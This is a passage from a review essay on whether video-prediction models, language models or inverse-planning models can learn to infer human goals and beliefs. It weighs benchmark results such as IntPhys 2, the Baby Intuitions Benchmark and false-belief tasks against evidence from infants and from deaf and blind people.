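For V-JEPA 2, Meta increased the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos and images, and the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters. It also extended training and used longer, higher-resolution clips. Together these changes raised average accuracy on six tests of recognising actions and objects by 4 points, to 88.2%.

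The result closest to intentions comes from Epic-Kitchens-100, a collection of first-person cooking videos, where the task is to name the next action before it begins. With a trained probe on top, V-JEPA 2 had the right action among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, a 44% improvement on the previous best model. Its embeddings therefore carry information about what people will do next. But Meta chose YouTube training clips that resembled scenes in several datasets, including the Epic-Kitchens training videos, so the model was already familiar with kitchens. A model could also predict many actions by learning what people usually do in a given situation. For example, it can learn that someone holding a knife over an onion is about to cut it without representing the person's goal of making dinner.

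### Physics from watching

Most of the evidence for learning by prediction concerns objects. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran the first V-JEPA on pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible. Its prediction error was higher for the impossible clip on 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab, where guessing would give 50%. A network that predicts pixels and two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

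The successes were uneven. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on whether objects need support, compared with 58% for untrained networks, and 75% on gravity, compared with 55%. But training brought no significant gain on solidity or collisions, which Garrido and colleagues suspect is mainly due to the model's low frame rate. The solidity result matters for understanding people, because walking around a wall makes sense only if people can't walk through it.

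Many developmental psychologists believe that infants start life with "core knowledge", innate or very early systems for reasoning about objects, numbers, space and agents. Garrido and colleagues argue from V-JEPA's successes that deep learning systems don't need core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. They also found that V-JEPA did better than chance on IntPhys after training on only 128 hours of instructional video, and scored well after 1,289 hours. If a model can learn that objects persist without having that idea built in, perhaps it can learn that people have goals in the same way.

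Garrido and colleagues' argument depends on V-JEPA having learned physics, rather than something that happens to correlate with physics in these clips. A network learning from scratch wouldn't show that infants learn the same way, but their argument doesn't require that.

### Harder tests of the same ability

Several of the same researchers soon helped to build a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It uses realistic scenes in which objects pass out of sight, sometimes because the camera moves. Its videos come in sets of four, so that the same motion appears once where it is possible and once where it isn't. For example, a ball rolling straight down a path is possible if the path is clear and impossible if a brick is in the way.

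The first V-JEPA scored 98% on the original IntPhys but 54% on the new benchmark. V-JEPA 2 fell from 87% to 57.5%, while people scored 96%. If anything, the models' scores are too high, since Bordes and colleagues tried most of the models with about a dozen settings and reported the best result. The vision-language models in the comparison are now out of date, but the V-JEPA result is harder to dismiss. Hristov and colleagues used the same videos to test a probe on V-JEPA 2's embeddings, and it did no better, scoring 58%.

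A defender could argue that models fail IntPhys 2 because of limited memory. It hides objects for longer than earlier benchmarks do, and a model that had learned that objects persist would still fail if the object disappeared before the start of the stretch of video it can process. A defender could also argue that prediction error is a poor measure of what the network has learned. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes on each layer of V-JEPA 2. About a third of the way through the network, the probes' accuracy at distinguishing possible from impossible IntPhys clips jumped from near chance to between 85% and 95%, and it declined again towards the output. So the network contains information that separates these clips, and some of it is harder to find in the final embeddings. But those clips came from the original IntPhys, and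 the probe results on IntPhys 2 make it unlikely that the network has a general grasp of physics that prediction error fails to reveal. V-JEPA 2 still did better on IntPhys 2 than VideoMAE 2, a network trained to fill in missing pixels, whose probe scored 49%.

Another problem with the easier benchmarks is that many impossible events, such as an object jumping between places, also involve unusual motion, which a model might detect without grasping the physics. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, therefore flipped clips left to right, turned them upside down and played them backwards. All three changes preserve the basic statistics of the motion, but only the last two can break the laws of physics. On GRASP, V-JEPA's error rose for the upside-down and backward clips but not for the mirrored ones, as it should. On IntPhys,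 where V-JEPA had done best, the pattern reversed, and the error rose for the mirrored clips. This is so far only a conference abstract, but the test is clever, and the split result makes the 98% harder to rely on.

Prediction error also changes with edits unrelated to physics. Hristov and colleagues found that tinting or darkening a whole clip lowered V-JEPA 2's average error. Replacing a clip with a single repeated frame raised the error, even though a still picture is easy to predict.

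Xu and Cai tested whether the prediction error occurs where the violation does. They marked where and when each violation became visible and compared the error there with the average over the whole clip. For a V-JEPA trained on footage from children's head-mounted cameras, accuracy on events that break the continuity of an object's path fell from about 80% to 54% when they counted only the marked area, so most of that apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. Accuracy rose from 68% to 73% for a larger V-JEPA trained on internet video, so the problem isn't universal.

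Early in training, the two scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. The whole-clip score was right on 66 pairs and the local score on 71, both less than half, so the model showed little physical understanding at that stage and the disagreement reveals little about it. By the end of training the scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they had agreed equally often before training began, so agreement alone shows nothing about learning either.

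*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows the logic of the prediction argument more closely. It uses 300 pairs of nearly identical opening frames with opposite futures. In one pair, a box sits a few millimetres short of the point where it would tip off a table in the first frame, and a few millimetres past it in the second. Eleven video generators continued both frames, and a pair counted as solved only if both outcomes were right. The best generator, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of pairs, while guessing would solve 25%.

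Scores fall below chance partly because the marking is strict. A generator that always shows the box falling scores zero, and unclear videos count as wrong. Luo and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on this marking, in which they moved objects in equal steps, only one of which crossed the tipping point. The generators changed the outcome they showed about as often on steps that made no difference as on the one that did. A vision-language model that answered in words from the same frames changed its answer on 61% of the crossing steps and 15% of the others, so the information needed to tell them apart was visible. When the prompt included the correct outcome, the best generator solved 73.7% of pairs, so it could usually draw the right outcome but couldn't work out for itself what that outcome was.

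None of the 11 generators was a V-JEPA model, so supporters of predicting embeddings can object that the test didn't cover their approach. The result still counts against the third step of the argument, because the box's position determines what happens next and the generators didn't use it, despite a huge amount of training on prediction. The likely reason is that ordinary footage contains few boxes that are about to tip, so getting them wrong adds almost nothing to the average error. Goals shape far more footage than tipping points do, so models are more likely to learn about them. But models may overlook cues to those goals, such as a slightly wider grip on a bottle or a glance at one of two cans, as easily as a few millimetres of overhang.

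### Learning from a child's point of view

Models might learn more from footage of what infants see than from edited tutorials, but in one study they didn't. Infants see the same few rooms and people over and over, from close up. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of footage from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance. In the same study, V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%.

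Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and suggest adding information about the child's own movements. They may be right, but when every model scores near chance, the benchmark can't show whether one set of training videos is better than another.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a different network that learned much more from similar footage, 868 hours of recordings from 34 children. The network receives one complete frame and a tenth of the blocks from another frame less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest. Since the first frame shows what everything looks like, the blocks from the second are needed mainly to show how things moved. The trained network scored close to 100% on most categories of a test in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates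 objects. The standard V-JEPA 2 did too, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's recordings did not. A version of the new network trained on a single child's 132 hours performed about as well as the full version on most tasks. V-JEPA's failure on children's footage therefore reflects the limits of V-JEPA at least as much as those of the footage.

This test is easier than IntPhys 2, because no object goes out of sight and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame is. The network also receives the hand's final position, which an observer of intentions would have to predict. Providing it was reasonable, since Aw and colleagues wanted to test whether the network could work out what happens to the object.

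Aw and colleagues also provide a way to compare V-JEPA 2's training with an infant's experience. They equate 868 hours with about three months of waking life, which works out at 9.5 hours a day, or roughly 3,500 hours a year. At that rate, the 11-month-olds who took BIB had been awake for about 3,200 hours. The collections behind V-JEPA 2 contain 168, 614, 134,000 and 1.6 million hours of video, or about 1.73 million in total:

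1,730,000 ÷ 3,200 ≈ 540

That is about 540 times as much as the infants had seen, or nearly 500 years of being awake. The network processed less than this, because Meta filtered the largest collection and training used short samples. The V-JEPA 2 model that Xu and Cai tested had processed about 405 million samples. If each lasted two seconds, the length they assume for their own clips, the total is about 225,000 hours, or 70 times what the infants had seen.

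Infants need far less video than V-JEPA 2 had, which suggests that they start with more built in, learn more efficiently or learn from something besides watching. This matters less for machines, because there is plenty of footage and needing more of it would not prevent a network from learning to grasp intentions.

### Learned models on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

These physics results are only indirect evidence about minds. Balls don't have goals, so a model could predict every collision perfectly and still treat people as objects that sometimes change direction. Success at physics would show that prediction can uncover things that aren't visible in any frame, and would give a model some of the knowledge it needs to judge whether a route is efficient. Failure would make success with goals less likely, since goals are harder to see than solid objects. To answer the question directly, researchers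 have to test models on agents.

BIB makes this possible because networks can be given the same six tasks as the infants. Stojnić and colleagues tested three networks. Two predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of video. Of the first two, one encoded the earlier frames separately and the other encoded them in sequence. The researchers first trained all three on thousands of BIB-style animations that showed only expected behaviour and presented the elements of the tests separately. In one training animation, for instance, an agent chose between two objects that were always right next to it.

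The networks learned the training animations well but mostly failed to combine what they had learned. When the two objects swapped places, the infants expected the agent to go to the same object. The network that encoded frames separately predicted that it would go to the same place, and the other two made no clear prediction. All three predicted that an efficient agent would stay efficient, even more strongly than the infants did. None made that prediction for an agent that had wandered about before.

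Stojnić and colleagues also put the networks' errors and the infants' looking times on a common scale and calculated the typical gap between them across the six tasks. The gap was 0.297 for the network that predicted frames, and 0.319 and 0.492 for the other two. A hypothetical model that never registers surprise had a gap of only 0.143.

The comparison with infants is harsh. Infants showed no reliable difference on four of the six tasks, so a model that never reacts resembles them on most of the benchmark. A network that correctly reacted to the pointless trip for the key would resemble the infants less. The failure to connect agents with objects is the more informative result.

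Later networks did better on that task. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each network got right on BIB's full dataset, where guessing would get 50%.

| Task | Next move, frames separate | Next move, frames in sequence | Next frame | Hein and Diepold | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Directed | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 73.7 |
| Multi-Agent | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
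| Efficient-Agent (one of two versions) | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Inefficient-Agent | 73.3 | 55.7 | 50.1 | 29.5 | 80.4 |
| Instrumental-Action, barrier in the way | 47.2 | 56.6 | 62.5 | 82.1 | 21.4 |

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, describe a small video transformer that they first presented in 2022. A transformer can directly compare any part of its input with any other, which should help it connect an agent with an object. This one concentrates on the three patches of each frame that change most. It got 82.1% of the Goal-Directed pairs right, and simple probes could recover the positions of agents, goals and keys from its internal activity. Its low score on the Inefficient-Agent task is not clearly a failure, because BIB's full dataset counts a higher prediction error as correct when the wasteful agent used to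 be efficient, and it is doubtful whether infants make that distinction.

Hein and Diepold then looked at how the network got its answers and found weaknesses. To predict which object the agent would choose, it relied most often on the last two frames of the earlier video, where the agent has reached the object. It may therefore have learned only that this agent belongs next to that object. Csibra raised the same objection about infants who watch a hand reach for a bear. On tasks with a key, the network predicted in 47% of cases that the agent's first step would land at least partly on the key, even when the key was far away. In the training animations, the key had always been right beside the agent. The network also tended to make the barrier vanish near the end of the video, whether or not the agent had used the key. In the Multi-Agent task, it sometimes drew the familiar agent where a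 new one should have been.

This network also had help beyond video, because its training targets included the agent's position as well as the next frame. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, trained a transformer on pixels alone. It still got 73.7% of the Goal-Directed pairs right, which is the best evidence so far that predicting video can teach a network to link agents with objects. But it scored only 21.4% when a barrier blocked the agent's way. It had apparently learned that barriers fade after a certain number of frames, and in the test the agent needed longer than that to fetch the key.

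Li and colleagues also tested their network on new tasks, with new training animations for them. One is almost the same as BIB's Goal-Directed task, except that a grey square hides how the agent starts to move, and the network's score dropped to 40.8%. In another pair of tasks, an object moves to a different room while the agent either watches or is away. The network was right 97.5% of the time when the agent had watched and 2.4% when it hadn't, because it almost always predicted that the agent would go to where the object really was. It is uncertain whether infants do any better, given the failed replications, but a network like this would misread Ben in the anchovies example.

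Hein and Diepold list a Bayesian model that scores above 95% on all six tasks, but it starts from a symbolic description of each scene and was built for this kind of problem.

These networks are tiny by current standards and learned only from animated shapes. Hein and Diepold's has about 770,000 parameters, while V-JEPA 2 has a billion. The small networks' failures show that learning to predict a narrow set of videos encourages shortcuts, but the argument is about learning to predict a million hours of video of real people, which these results don't test. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published BIB results for V-JEPA 2 or any other encoder trained on natural video at that scale. The test would need adapting, because a BIB episode can last two minutes and the observer has to connect nine short videos, while V-JEPA 2 trained on clips of at most 64 frames. It would also need the controls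 that the physics tests lacked at first, such as checking that the error rises when the agent turns towards the wrong object.

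## The case that text already teaches intentions

Nobody in the kitchen clip explains what the woman wants. A novelist describing the same moment would probably write that she stretched for the can, couldn't reach it and went to find a chair, and any reader would know her goal. Writers regularly convey people's goals this way in novels, letters, recipes, police reports and advice columns. A model trained on enough of this text might learn to understand intentions without any video.

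### What writers put into words

Writers name people's goals, which a model trained to predict video has to infer because no frame shows them. Ordinary verbs such as "reach for", "hide" and "look for" describe a movement and its goal together, and words like "because" and "so that" connect actions to reasons. Writers also describe cases that are hard to film, such as someone who intends to review a book but hasn't opened it, or someone who picked up a can of anchovies because he thought it held tuna.

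The prediction argument applies to text at least as well as to video. A language model learns by predicting the next word. To continue "She put the can back because", it needs what the story has revealed about what she wanted, and a good guess at her reason directly lowers its error. A video model can often predict the next frames from the motion of her arm alone.

Text has gaps too. People mostly write about what seems worth mentioning, so hardly anyone records that they walked around a table because they couldn't walk through it. They also misreport their reasons, sometimes on purpose, and rarely describe differences as fine as the one between gripping a bottle to drink and gripping it to pour. A model could still learn from text what people generally want and how they act on it, and researchers have spent several years testing whether language models have done so.

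### False beliefs in stories

Most of these tests use false-belief tasks. In the standard one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look when she comes back. Children usually begin to answer correctly between the ages of three and five. The task is mainly about belief, but predicting what Sally does also requires knowing that she wants the marble.

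Michal Kosinski tested 11 language models on 40 such tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch so that the models couldn't have memorised them, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4 solved 75%, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes as comparable to six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training on language.

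*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) responded to an early version of these results by making small changes to the stories. In one of the originals, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would believe it held chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks and that the model that failed was GPT-3-davinci-003, which is older than GPT-4 (quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025).

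Ullman was right that a model that makes this mistake isn't keeping track of what the person knows, but the reason for the mistake matters. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-container stories step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. That is a gap in common sense about seeing, and text may teach it poorly because the point is too obvious to write down.

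*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at identifying indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection, but did badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT could draw the right conclusion but tended not to commit to it. LLaMA2 scored higher than people on the faux pas test, but probably only because it tended to answer that characters didn't know things. Both results were misleading, which is a good reason not to take scores on these tests at face value.

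Later tests with harder stories had mixed results. In 2025 Melanie Sclar and colleagues searched for stories that models would get wrong, trying different combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving objects. On the stories they found, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. But the search was designed to find the worst cases, and both models date from 2024.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what language alone can teach. They gave 41 openly available models 192 short passages ending in phrases like "John thinks the book is in the", and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible locations. In 14 models, these probabilities reliably depended on whether John had seen the book move. The best model scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Trott and colleagues conclude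 that the statistics of language explain some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to what others know.

That conclusion applies only to small models. The largest in the main analysis had about 32 billion parameters, and accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The best model had 13 billion, so if the trend continued, one ten times larger would roughly match people. Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the", and the effect was at least as large in some models as in people. A learner could apparently pick up this fairly subtle fact about "think" from text alone.

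### Playing against an opponent

In a story, the writer has already selected the facts that matter. A game tests whether a model can predict someone's next action from their earlier ones. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations, so players had to anticipate its reactions to do well.

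GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from people. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, but 27.8 when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. It could evidently reason about the employer but didn't unless told to. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents of three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted to each level and beat the human average. The comparison favored the models, since people had three seconds to choose each move and the prompts listed the earlier moves. Still, OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it would be hard to argue now that models trained mainly on text can't anticipate a strategic opponent.

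### Beliefs, photographs and code

A model could pass these tests by reasoning about minds or in some more general way. To find out which, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers ran the model on two closely matched stories, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer shifted.

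One group of heads, in the middle and upper layers, mattered when a character's belief had fallen out of date. A largely separate group in later layers retrieved the location the model gave as its answer. Sahin and colleagues then replaced the character with a photograph taken before the object moved, and later with a few lines of Python. In Python, `b = a.copy()` keeps the old values when `a` changes, but `b = a` doesn't. Much the same heads mattered in all three cases. The correlation between the heads' effects was 0.76 for beliefs and photographs and 0.90 for beliefs and code.

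The model's internal signals for outdated photographs and outdated beliefs were also partly interchangeable. When Sahin and colleagues added the photograph signal while the model read about a person, the answer shifted by 23.2 units, slightly more than the 20.9 from the belief signal. Transfer in other directions was weaker, and they leave open whether the model also uses some processing specific to beliefs.

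So this model seems to treat Sally's belief largely as a record that no longer matches the world. That is enough to predict where she will look, and it may be enough for Ben and his anchovies. Li and colleagues' video-trained network lacked this ability. But a photograph can also be out of date, and it has no desires. Keeping track of outdated information is only part of understanding an intention, and these tasks reveal little about how a language model represents desires.

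### Captions against video encoders

All of these models received the scenes as text. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025, revised 2026) compares text and video on the same scenes, using 250 silent three-second clips of two people doing everyday things together. In each trial, a participant watched three clips and chose the odd one out, based on what the people were doing. The 245 participants made 49,484 choices, from which Garcia and Isik calculated how similar each pair of clips seemed to people.

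They then used a model's embeddings to calculate how similar each pair was, and compared the two rankings. The score, R², is the square of the correlation between the rankings, so 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For language models, they embedded captions instead of the clips.

| Model | Input | R² before extra training | R² after training on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, the best caption model | Captions | 0.134 | not trained |
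| CLIP | Still frames | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| X3D-M, the best video encoder | Video | 0.124 | not trained |
| TimeSformer | Video | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| VideoMAE | Video | 0.087 | 0.124 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Video | 0.058 | 0.165 |

Before extra training, the best caption model, MPNet, matched participants better than any video encoder did, but only by a tiny margin. This still seems to favor text, since participants had seen only the clips and MPNet had only captions. However, MPNet was the best of 22 caption models, and the video encoder X3D-M beat the other 21. Averaged over all the models tested, the video encoders did slightly better, at about 0.09 compared with 0.08, though this average is a little unfair to text because some of the language models weren't designed for comparing sentences. MPNet had a much larger lead over V-JEPA, the family that comes closest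 to learning from video by prediction alone.

The caption models also had help from people. For the caption dataset, 150 people each watched ten clips and wrote a sentence about every one, giving six captions per clip. These writers had already recognised the people in the clips, worked out what they were doing and decided what to mention. "Try" and "help" are among their most common verbs. The result therefore shows that a short description preserves much of what people notice in a social scene, but not that a model trained on text could have noticed it.

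### Training on human choices

Garcia and Isik then trained several of the vision models on the participants' choices, adjusting less than 2% of each model's parameters. If people judged clips *i* and *j* more similar and *k* the odd one out, the training penalised the model by

max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. The penalty disappears once the odd clip is further from *i* than *j* is, by a margin of 0.2. A second part of the training matched the overall pattern of distances to the human one. They used 200 clips for training and tested the models on the other 50.

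V-JEPA 2 rose from 0.087 to 0.172, and V-JEPA 2.1, a smaller model, rose from 0.058 to 0.165. Both then scored higher than the captions. To check whether the models had learned only information that captions contain, Garcia and Isik trained another copy of V-JEPA 2.1 in the same way, but on the similarities between MPNet's caption embeddings instead of human choices. This copy reached only 0.123.

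This shows that imitating this caption model isn't enough to produce the full improvement. Garcia and Isik go further and conclude that the gains didn't come from captions. But the caption model scores only 0.134, and we would hardly expect a model trained to imitate it to do much better. Imitating captions also produced about three-fifths of the improvement that training on human choices did. After training on human choices, the captions also explained most of what V-JEPA 2.1 explained. The part that only the video model explained doubled, from 0.02 to 0.04. So people do seem to notice things in these clips that they leave out of captions, but the measured amount is small.

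The test set is small as well. Only 368 of the choices involved three test clips, and these covered 637 of the 1,225 possible pairs. Each choice compares three pairs, so each covered pair appeared in fewer than two choices on average. Training still clearly helped. For V-JEPA 2.1, Garcia and Isik estimated the gain by resampling at between 0.065 and 0.173. But the test is too small to show whether the 0.01 difference between MPNet and X3D-M is real.

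The sparse data also affect the 0.213 that Garcia and Isik give as the best achievable score. They calculated it from how well two halves of the human data agreed, so it estimates how well a second, equally noisy set of choices would predict the first. A model could do better because its predictions needn't contain the same noise. By the usual formula, a perfect model could reach the square root of 0.213, or about 0.46. V-JEPA 2's score of 0.172 therefore leaves more room for improvement than it would if 0.213 were the limit.

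### Whether the information was already there

Garcia and Isik argue that so little training helped so much because the video models already held much of the relevant information but didn't organise it as people do. Learning to predict hidden blocks doesn't particularly require an encoder to place a clip of two friends boxing for fun far from one of two strangers fighting. The encoder learns which differences matter from human choices.

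The strongest support comes from a test on animated shapes. Garcia and Isik froze V-JEPA 2.1 and trained a simple classifier to judge whether two shapes were friendly, neutral or adversarial, using 400 animations from PHASE, a benchmark in which shapes help, hinder or ignore each other. On 100 new animations, the classifier was right 55% of the time with the original encoder and 81% with the encoder that had been further trained on human choices. Guessing would score 33%, and people agree with each other about 83% of the time. Garcia and Isik call this "zero-shot" transfer, which is true only of the encoder, since the classifier learned from labelled animations. But the encoder's extra training had involved only real people, and it still made the relationships between shapes much easier for the classifier to identify.

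The explanation is plausible, because 200 three-second clips are unlikely to have taught the model from scratch what hostility looks like. But some of the information may not have come from video. CLIP, which learned from captioned still images, also improved, though less than any of the video models. A stricter test would give the same training to an untrained encoder, which Garcia and Isik did not do. If that encoder improved as much, the information must have come from the human choices rather than the earlier training.

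The study doesn't directly test whether models understand intentions. The most common activities in the clips include crying, laughing, drumming and brushing, and anyone can group the drumming clips without considering why people are drumming. The study weakens a simple version of the case for text, because the extra training contained no words. But it doesn't restore the claim that prediction alone is enough, because the models needed thousands of human judgments to organize what they had learned usefully.

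### What bodies reveal

Some of what vision models lack is simpler than motives or words. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) used the same 250 clips and people's ratings of features such as whether the two people were facing each other. They used software to estimate the 3D positions of 45 points on each body, then compared how well these positions and the embeddings of more than 350 vision models predicted the ratings.

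The body positions beat 99% of the models at predicting whether people faced each other, 98% at predicting whether they were acting together physically, and about three-quarters at predicting whether they were communicating. Only the advantage for facing was statistically significant. Qin and Isik reduced the 270 numbers describing the two bodies to 12, which gave each person's location and the direction they faced. These did almost as well. Without depth, the same features had correlations that were lower by 0.29 on average.

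Adding the 12 numbers to a vision model's embeddings improved the predictions for most models, so this information evidently wasn't easy to use from the embeddings alone. A caption like "two people talking in a kitchen" doesn't contain it. Knowing exactly where the woman at the shelf is and which way she faces would help a model tell that she is reaching for the can rather than the jar next to it. But Qin and Isik averaged the positions over each clip, which discards all the movement, and they expect that recognising motivations and intentions will take more than these features.

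Models can also learn from human perception by training on brain activity. In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) trained a small audio-video model to predict brain activity in six people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They used activity from the superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in social perception. The model got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even when the test excluded *Friends*, but not at recognising sentiment or emotion in YouTube clips of people talking to a camera. The benefits of Garcia and Isik's training carried over much further, from real people to shapes, but the two studies differ in too many ways for us to know why.

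### Deaf people without early language

Some deaf children have ordinary sight but grow up with very little access to language, so studying them helps to separate what children learn by watching from what they learn through conversation. Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign fluently. In an early study by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal, only 35% of 26 deaf children passed two versions of the Sally task, although their average age was over ten (reviewed in Meristo and Surian, 2025, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*).

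Deafness itself doesn't explain the delay. In a second study, deaf children with a signing deaf relative at home passed an average of 2.7 out of three false-belief tasks, about the same as hearing preschoolers. Children who had learned to sign later passed an average of 1.4, though their teachers rated their language skills about as highly as those of the first group. The wording of the questions doesn't fully explain the delay either. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* notes that the delay also appears on tasks that need very little language.

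Meristo and colleagues tested toddlers by tracking where they looked as a cartoon cat searched for a mouse that had moved. All ten hearing toddlers looked first at the place where the cat falsely believed the mouse was, and none of the ten with hearing loss did. A result this clean from such a small sample is hard to trust, especially since Kampis and colleagues found no sign of this kind of anticipation in 160 hearing toddlers.

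The best-known evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children at a new school began to create a sign language in the late 1970s. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed signers over two years. Adults who had learned an early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and failed false-belief tasks. Those whose language developed during the study also improved at the tasks. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups because the same people improved, but something else in their lives may also have changed.

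Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never acquired a conventional language. The four communicated with family and friends through gestures they had invented, and had spent around 30 years watching other people. In one task, each participant chose a plate of four cookies, discovered that the cookies were fake, and then earned money for predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. In another, participants found a key in a matchbox and had to predict whether a newcomer would pair the matchbox with something to light or with a lock.

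None of the four passed either task. They predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth, as if everyone knew what they knew. Yet they did as well as the comparison groups at working out what another person could see and at remembering what an outdated photograph showed. For these four adults, understanding an outdated photograph wasn't enough for understanding an outdated belief, whereas Qwen used largely the same components for both.

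Only four adults without a conventional language took the cookie task, and all four failed. But only four of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling passed it. If language made no difference, there would still be about a one in seven chance that all four adults without a conventional language failed. The finding is more convincing alongside the studies of deaf children than alone.

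This evidence is mainly about beliefs. Hearing infants seem to understand reaches and detours long before they can follow an explanation. These Nicaraguan adults also lived ordinary social lives, which would be difficult without recognising what other people were trying to do. In another Nicaraguan study from Meristo and Surian's review, people who had learned to sign late could describe several kinds of mental state when retelling a cartoon, but often left out ignorance and deception. So watching probably teaches people about goals, and language matters most when someone acts on a mistaken belief.

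### Blind children

Blind children have full access to spoken language but little or no sight. If watching people were essential to understanding other minds, these children should have lasting difficulties. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave false-belief tasks to 116 children aged seven to ten. The 23 who were totally blind scored significantly lower than the sighted children, and those with some vision scored in between. The size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability.

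Other studies have found little or no difference. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* describes evidence that the delay mainly affects children whose blindness has a neural cause, which suggests lack of sight isn't the main reason for it. Brain scans also show that adults blind from birth use the same brain regions as sighted adults when thinking about other people's minds.

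Sight therefore seems less important than language for understanding beliefs, which fits the case for text. But a blind child has more than text to learn from. She can hear someone searching a cupboard, ask what they are looking for, and feel along the shelf for it herself.

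## The case that goal inference needs a model of rational action

A blind child who hears someone open one cupboard after another can work out that the person is looking for something, because people rarely go to that much trouble for nothing. A sighted child could conclude the same from watching, and a reader from a written account. On this view, the source of the evidence matters less than the observer's assumption that people have goals and don't usually take much more trouble than they need to. An observer who can work out what a sensible person would do can ask which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning.

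The claim that a machine "needs" a model of rational action could mean that engineers have to build one in, or only that any successful system will end up with one. In the second case, a network might still learn the model from video. Most of the evidence comes from systems with the model built in.

### Planning in reverse

A planner starts with a goal, a map and the effort each movement takes, and finds a route that takes little effort. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) reverse this process, inferring the goal from the route. They compare it to vision, which some researchers describe as graphics in reverse because a viewer infers a scene from a picture, while graphics software produces a picture from a scene. Their model is a quantitative version of Csibra and Gergely's teleological stance, the infant's expectation that agents take efficient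 routes to their goals.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely each goal was before the person moved, and P(actions | goal) is how likely a person with that goal would be to act this way. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each candidate goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The assumption of rationality makes P(actions | goal) smaller the more unnecessary effort the actions involve.

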